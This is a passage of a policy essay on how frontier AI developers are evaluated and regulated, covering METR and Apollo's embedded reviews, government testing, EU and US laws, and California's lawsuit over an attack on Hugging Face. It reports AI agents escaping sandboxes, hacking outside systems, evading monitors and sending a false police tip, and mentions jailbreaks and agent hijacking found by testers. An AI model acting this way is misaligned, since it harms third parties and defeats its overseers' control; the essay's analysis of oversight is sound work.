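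Some of Anthropic's other evaluators still work under such a veto. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish its review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A frank review would be useful because, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed that for eleven months it overlooked a gap in a filter for such misuse. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

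Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, which worries some experts, Reuters reports. METR is about as financially independent as such a group can be. It relies on donations, accepts no payment for its evaluations, and secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it can't do this work unless a company gives it access.

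Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will never reach some of them. He is right that they can only review a sample. But six is not an absurd number, since the American bank stress test of 2009 used a little over 150 examiners and analysts for 19 firms, or about eight per firm.

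The bank examiners' bigger advantage was knowing what to check. They had decades of practice and an agreed measure, capital, to compare with the expected losses. AI evaluators have nothing similar for loss of control. Experts would disagree about what an evaluator's approval certifies, which makes it much less useful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She concludes that companies should publish the evidence itself so that others can argue about it.

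Deep access also makes evaluators a target for thieves, who could attack one evaluator holding several companies' secrets instead of attacking each company separately. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

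### How METR caught an understatement

In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used this kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and a private version of its August risk report.

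*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI has sped up progress. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

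Anthropic's public sentence was therefore accurate but misleading. One of the company's own indicators was 1.5% below the threshold, with uncertainty far larger than that gap, but most readers would have assumed the company was well below it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without the private version, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen the discrepancy.

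In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

METR also made its own estimate for October, judging that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the newest model let them work up to 12 times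 as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Readers can't fully check outside evaluations. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

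Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk METR worries about. This is a good argument against Cotra's call to publish, at least for this kind of evidence, but it doesn't apply to showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, who could test METR's judgement without helping competitors speed up.

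Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published. METR may not have caused this, because McCandlish had already promised a statement on where the company stood. The evidence of METR's influence is clearer from earlier in the year. In May 2026, METR found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

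Outside evaluators needed an invitation to do any of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk report, but it had not done so for the August edition when thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

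| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

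OpenAI links the agreements to its promises under the White House accord on superintelligence. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed made public, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims partly answer Cotra because they are specific enough for an outsider to look for evidence against them. The last claim is especially worth testing because GPT-6.2 Astra had become better at evading such monitoring in some of OpenAI's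 tests.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication, which could make a warning less useful if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

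Conversations with employees have stricter rules. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in the same article that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

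OpenAI's failure in July shows why these limits matter. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some staff knew that the agents had a message board, but the leaders handling the incidents did not. An assessor could not have discovered this gap from a saved copy of the model. They would most likely have learned of it from a worried engineer or a message thread, and an engineer who has to go through the company first may keep quiet.

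OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi thinks the four groups are good choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but says the arrangement doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI gives more groups access than Anthropic does, but each has a narrower view, which is better for answering a known question than for finding a problem nobody has thought to ask about.

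Narrow projects can still find weaknesses quickly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, after a three-week project by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The companies' own tests had probably missed some fairly easy weaknesses, since one or two outsiders could find new ones in less than a month.

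### What happens when a developer submits a model to a government

In the United States, the main contact for developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

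A developer agrees to share a model and often sends a version with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can then test it in a classified environment. Specialists from other agencies may take part and advise through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's testers can tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides whether to fix any problems and when to release the model.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows how this can work. In July 2025, CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown security flaws in it. They thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, until they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's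 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the case as proof that voluntary cooperation brings real improvements, and the case is a good example of such an improvement. But CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked it only after release, so it found the flaws in a product that people were already using.

Governments also bring knowledge that companies lack. A company can't tell how close a model's answer comes to a working nuclear weapon, but a specialist with a security clearance can. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to get a weapon and where they are stuck. That could improve estimates of how many people will attempt an attack, though they would probably still be imprecise. Because CAISI tests models from several companies, it can notice when one developer's safeguards are weaker than another's.

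### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that expanded the security agencies' role in testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

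Besides providing for model testing, the order gives defenders a head start. It directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing repairs. If a model is good at finding such flaws, these measures may reduce harm more than testing it would, since the flaws exist whether or not the company releases the model.

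The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or permission before release. Developers can decline to take part, and those that participate can release their models whatever the testers find. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House said in early August that it had finished the framework by the deadline and had begun talks on next steps.

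In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu accepts the voluntary design but criticises how it works. The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider would catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to some of the most powerful models. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already hold the necessary clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. This extra step would take time, but it is badly needed because the testing is secret and has only one judge.

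### Britain's place in the queue

UK AISI has published more about its tests than CAISI disclosed in its May announcement. AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows both the usefulness and the limits of early access. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

OpenAI said it fixed the weakness and other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that version before OpenAI released it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but AISI had evidence only about safeguards that OpenAI had since changed. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, objects that the public had to trust OpenAI's account and that no company has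 to act on AISI's findings. A few more days for a retest would have addressed the first, narrower objection.

AISI may get less time to test models before release. City A.M. reported in September 2026 that the US government had asked companies to let its agencies test new models first. eWeek has since reported that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing. If US agencies test first and the release date doesn't move, AISI gets only the time that remains, which may be none. It can still test models after release, and in October it published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Results at that stage can lead to fixes but come too late to affect the decision to release.

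The American request has a case behind it, since the companies are American and their government has the most to lose from a leak. But the two institutes know different things, and AISI has found serious problems that developers' own tests missed. Testing at the same time would keep the American head start small and require little more from the companies than a second set of access arrangements.

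### Where voluntary testing falls short

The developers who most need outside testing can decline it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it reported no pre-release safety tests. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company may have run some without saying so, and the model is probably too weak to be dangerous. But DeepSeek published the weights, so it could not have withdrawn the model if someone had later found a dangerous ability.

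In defense of the voluntary design, the White House argues that burdensome regulation would stifle the innovation behind America's lead and delay the deployment of secure technology. CAISI says its agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances, which a detailed statute might not be. A defender could add that companies hand over versions of their models that lack safeguards because they trust the testers to help them, and that a company facing a compulsory examination might share only what the law required. Cotra's doubts about the science are also a reason not to impose a compulsory pass mark, at least for loss of control.

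These are good reasons not to fix the content of the tests in law, but less persuasive reasons to let a company skip testing altogether. A government could require a developer to submit its model and still let the testers change the tests every month.

Another weakness of the June 2026 order is that it covers only hacking. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This may be a sensible division of labour, since the NSA has a natural advantage in hacking and CAISI tests for chemical and biological dangers under its own agreements. But neither the order nor CAISI's announcement mentions testing whether a model acts against its operators' wishes, which was the main problem in the summer's incidents.

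Thirty days is also short. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company, and Active Site's laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks before anyone analysed the results. A month is enough to run automated hacking tests and look for jailbreaks, but testers could complete a new study of people using the model only if they began with an earlier version.

Government testers also publish little about what they learn. CAISI announced how many evaluations it had done, but not what they showed or whether any company changed its plans as a result. Testers have good reason to withhold the details of a weapon or a working attack, but less reason to withhold facts that would let outsiders judge the programme, such as how long each test lasted, whether the testers saw the final version of the model, and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

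The order's 30-day period ends on the day a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company may never come up for testing. Yet such models did much of the damage in July. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the research speed-up that METR measured also came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to share.

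Checks on a fixed schedule would cover these models better than checks tied to release dates. METR tried this in a pilot study in February and March 2026. The four participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR could examine whatever each company was using at the time, whether or not the company planned to sell it. The pilot covered only one month, though, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months later.

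## Legal duties and the power to stop a release

California was the first American state to pass a safety law for frontier models. The law requires developers to publish a plan for handling dangers found in testing, follow the plan, and report certain accidents, but it does not forbid them to release a model that their own tests show to be dangerous. The European Union goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, and it can order a model off the market. Developers do not need permission before a release in either place.

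### What three laws require

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. All three laws use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while the two state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶.

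| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must assess | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Much the same as in California |
| When | Before release and throughout the model's life. Serious incidents "without undue delay" | In a yearly framework and a report at each release. Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In a published framework. Incidents within 72 hours |
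| Who sees it | The European Commission's AI Office | The public. The state's emergency office also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What follows from a breach | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly an order to withdraw the model | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

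Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer to test its model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and secure the model. The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. A company that signs it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, promises to go ahead only if the model meets them, and sends the AI Office a report by the time of release. This promise is the closest any of these regimes comes to banning the release of a dangerous model.

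*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it, and it has to show in some other way that it complies.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) adds that the office can require a company to take a model off the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent developers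 formal questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

The European penalties are by far the heaviest. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own published framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This lets the attorney general enforce what was a voluntary safety framework, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same 50-death threshold as this law.

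In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. A deadline of about 72 hours would match practice in aviation and nuclear power, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

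### Why the July attack fell between the rules

European and Californian law had different gaps when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The European duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but an internal research model that OpenAI never sold did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI may have had to report that model's share of the attack if it was already on the European market. The Commission could not have fined anyone at the time, because its power to do so began about three weeks after the break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, Gao reports.

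The European rules suited the harm in the July attack but may not have covered the model. California's law, SB 53, does cover internal models. A large developer's framework has to explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's exam was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the July attack might qualify, though a company could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

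Even a law without these gaps might have changed little in July. Reporting deadlines generally run from the moment a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI was prompt by that standard, telling the public within about a day of finding evidence of the attack. A rule requiring companies to report near misses, such as the agents' escape to the internet in late May, would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

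Few countries have such a rule. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Lawmakers could close the gap in the European rules by applying the duties from the start of training, or from when a developer gives a model tools and a possible route to the internet. Developers train many experimental versions, so a full report on each would take a lot of work. A short check that the test environment is sealed would take much less, and would have been more useful in July than a report on a finished product.

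### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
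2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so on paper the accord covers an internal research model more clearly than the European law does. It also explicitly names the behaviour that caused the trouble in July.

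However, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. The company has no duty to show them to the government or the public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

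The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the six signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed on some, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

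In that order, the auditors could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could spend the month helping to improve the standards, but Cotra's objection to the word "auditing" is fairly strong here. The companies will also write the standards themselves.

The accord may still have some legal effect. Consumer protection law punishes businesses that deceive the public, so a state attorney general could bring a case against a company that publicly promises outside audits and then neglects them. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

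### The bill that failed the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make a version of these checks mandatory. He requested unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

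Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

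The 45-day review would have missed the July model too. A House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government intervene earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's *development* of AI if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Licensing would address one weakness of today's outside evaluations, which is that companies can pick any evaluator they like.

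According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the House package has a companion measure that would override for three years state rules on how developers build models, and Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. In September, the bill's main sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December.

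Objections to new rules do not always follow party lines. Two weeks before Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Kentucky Republican Rand Paul blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports Paul's worry that such a broad mandate could apply to search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions.

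### Suing over a foreseeable harm

A state can also act after the fact under laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that the testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

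Much depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

American lawyers often explain how foresight creates a duty with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Someone who skips a precaution is careless if

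B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that stopping the exam on 27 June would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that the loss from a break-in would be $100 million. If a sensible person would have put the chance of a break-in at 5%, the expected loss was $5 million and OpenAI should have stopped. If the chance looked like one in 1,000, the expected loss was $100,000 and it was reasonable to continue. These figures are invented, but they show why the two sides will argue about what OpenAI's staff knew in June. The formula comes from negligence law, which California is not using here, but the nuisance claim involves a similar comparison. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

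Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Recording fewer risks to avoid such claims would be dangerous and probably also poor legal strategy, since a court can ask what a careful developer would have foreseen, and METR had published a collection of agents' escapes and deceptions in May. Still, lawmakers who want candid lists of harms could protect companies that record a danger and act on it, and reserve penalties for those that record it and do nothing.

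OpenAI replies that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta did have similar accidents. But a common problem is easier to foresee, so this defence may help the state as much as it helps OpenAI.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents to the public but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If this is accurate, either the company's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts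 failed, or nobody rated this alert as severe.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For 80 incidents and two named defendants, that would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by treating each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state's demand for a court order requiring secure test environments and proper monitoring matters more, because a judge could then enforce safeguards that OpenAI now maintains by choice.

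Lawsuits are a poor tool for preventing the largest harms, though, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it at most a twentieth of the incentive it should have, and none if the disaster would also destroy the courts. This is an old argument for controlling some dangers in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

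### Should a government be able to block a model?

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving the US government a narrow power to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment shows that the risks are unacceptable, as Leath (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

One reason for such a power is that the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that could have made the exam safer, and the Philadelphia police who received Claude's false tip had no such contract with Anthropic. Another reason is that a company can't use a careless rival as an excuse when the same rule binds both, at least within one country. Finally, a state can demand records and punish a company for lying, while a private evaluator needs the company's invitation. If California's figures are right, the public had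 heard of only about a third of the incidents that OpenAI admitted to the state.

The Trump administration rejects new rules. In September, Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he has argued that tighter controls would weaken the United States against China. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he says existing law already gives the government adequate tools. When asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." His administration has also tried to weaken state rules. A December 2025 order directed federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

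California's lawsuit supports part of Trump's case because it shows that existing laws can apply to new dangers. But it came four months after the attack, and from a state rather than the federal government. Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, warns in Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that "delay is going to prove very costly". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that leaving AI as a "totally unregulated industry" would be dangerous, Business Standard reports. The rules Clark wants would also apply to Anthropic, which makes his view more credible, unless the company expects them to hurt its rivals more.

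That suspicion is central to the worry about *capture*, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, and a regulator that relies on them for data and staff may come to share their outlook. Trump makes nearly the opposite point, asking when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. AI leaders may believe what they say about the danger. Lawmakers can limit the advantage to big companies by exempting small ones. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

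Governments also lack experts. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports its work, but they don't work inside the companies (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). A badly understaffed regulator might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But UK AISI, a government body, has found serious flaws that developers missed, so the lack of expertise is largely a matter of hiring and pay.

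There is plenty of evidence that law moves slowly. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In the autumn of 2026 alone, OpenAI released two versions of Astra and withheld a third. But as with compulsory testing, a statute can grant the power to inspect and stop a model without specifying the tests in law.

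Trump's argument about China is harder to answer. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord. Amodei agrees that a pause would work only if China joined and others could verify it, and says he doesn't trust China at all. UK AISI estimates that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months. If Warner's 45-day review only added delay, it would use up between a fifth and three eighths of that lead. But developers already spend weeks testing a model before release, and the government could do its review during those weeks. A fixed wait also delays each release by the same amount without slowing the research behind it. An open-ended power to halt development could use up much more of the lead.

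The remaining objection is that a government could abuse the power, and events in June 2026 give it some weight. The administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

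The government took two models off the market without a clear law, which seems a better argument for passing one than for opposing regulation. Opponents can still cite it as a warning about what officials do with such power. A statute could specify which risks justify a block, how long it may last and who can appeal. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a block in federal court, which would also meet Cruz's request for independent judges. The judges would have to decide when a risk is unacceptable, and neither the companies nor the government has published a standard they could apply.

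## Preparing for harms that testing misses

A court or regulator can block a model only for a danger that somebody has found. Harms that every test missed appear later, and the damage depends on how soon people notice, whether they can stop the cause, and how well the victims cope. Preparation can limit that damage even if nobody foresaw the cause, just as keeping a lifebuoy by a garden pool and learning to revive a child help however the child got past the fence.

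Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for artificial intelligence, made this case in September 2026. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries have to "harden and build" their defences. He was answering a question about human extinction, but he said he was much more focused on cyberattacks, and his advice suits them better.

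### Noticing a problem while it is small

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to everyone else later, so that if something unexpected goes wrong early on, it affects fewer people. OpenAI planned to reserve Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to approved organisations.

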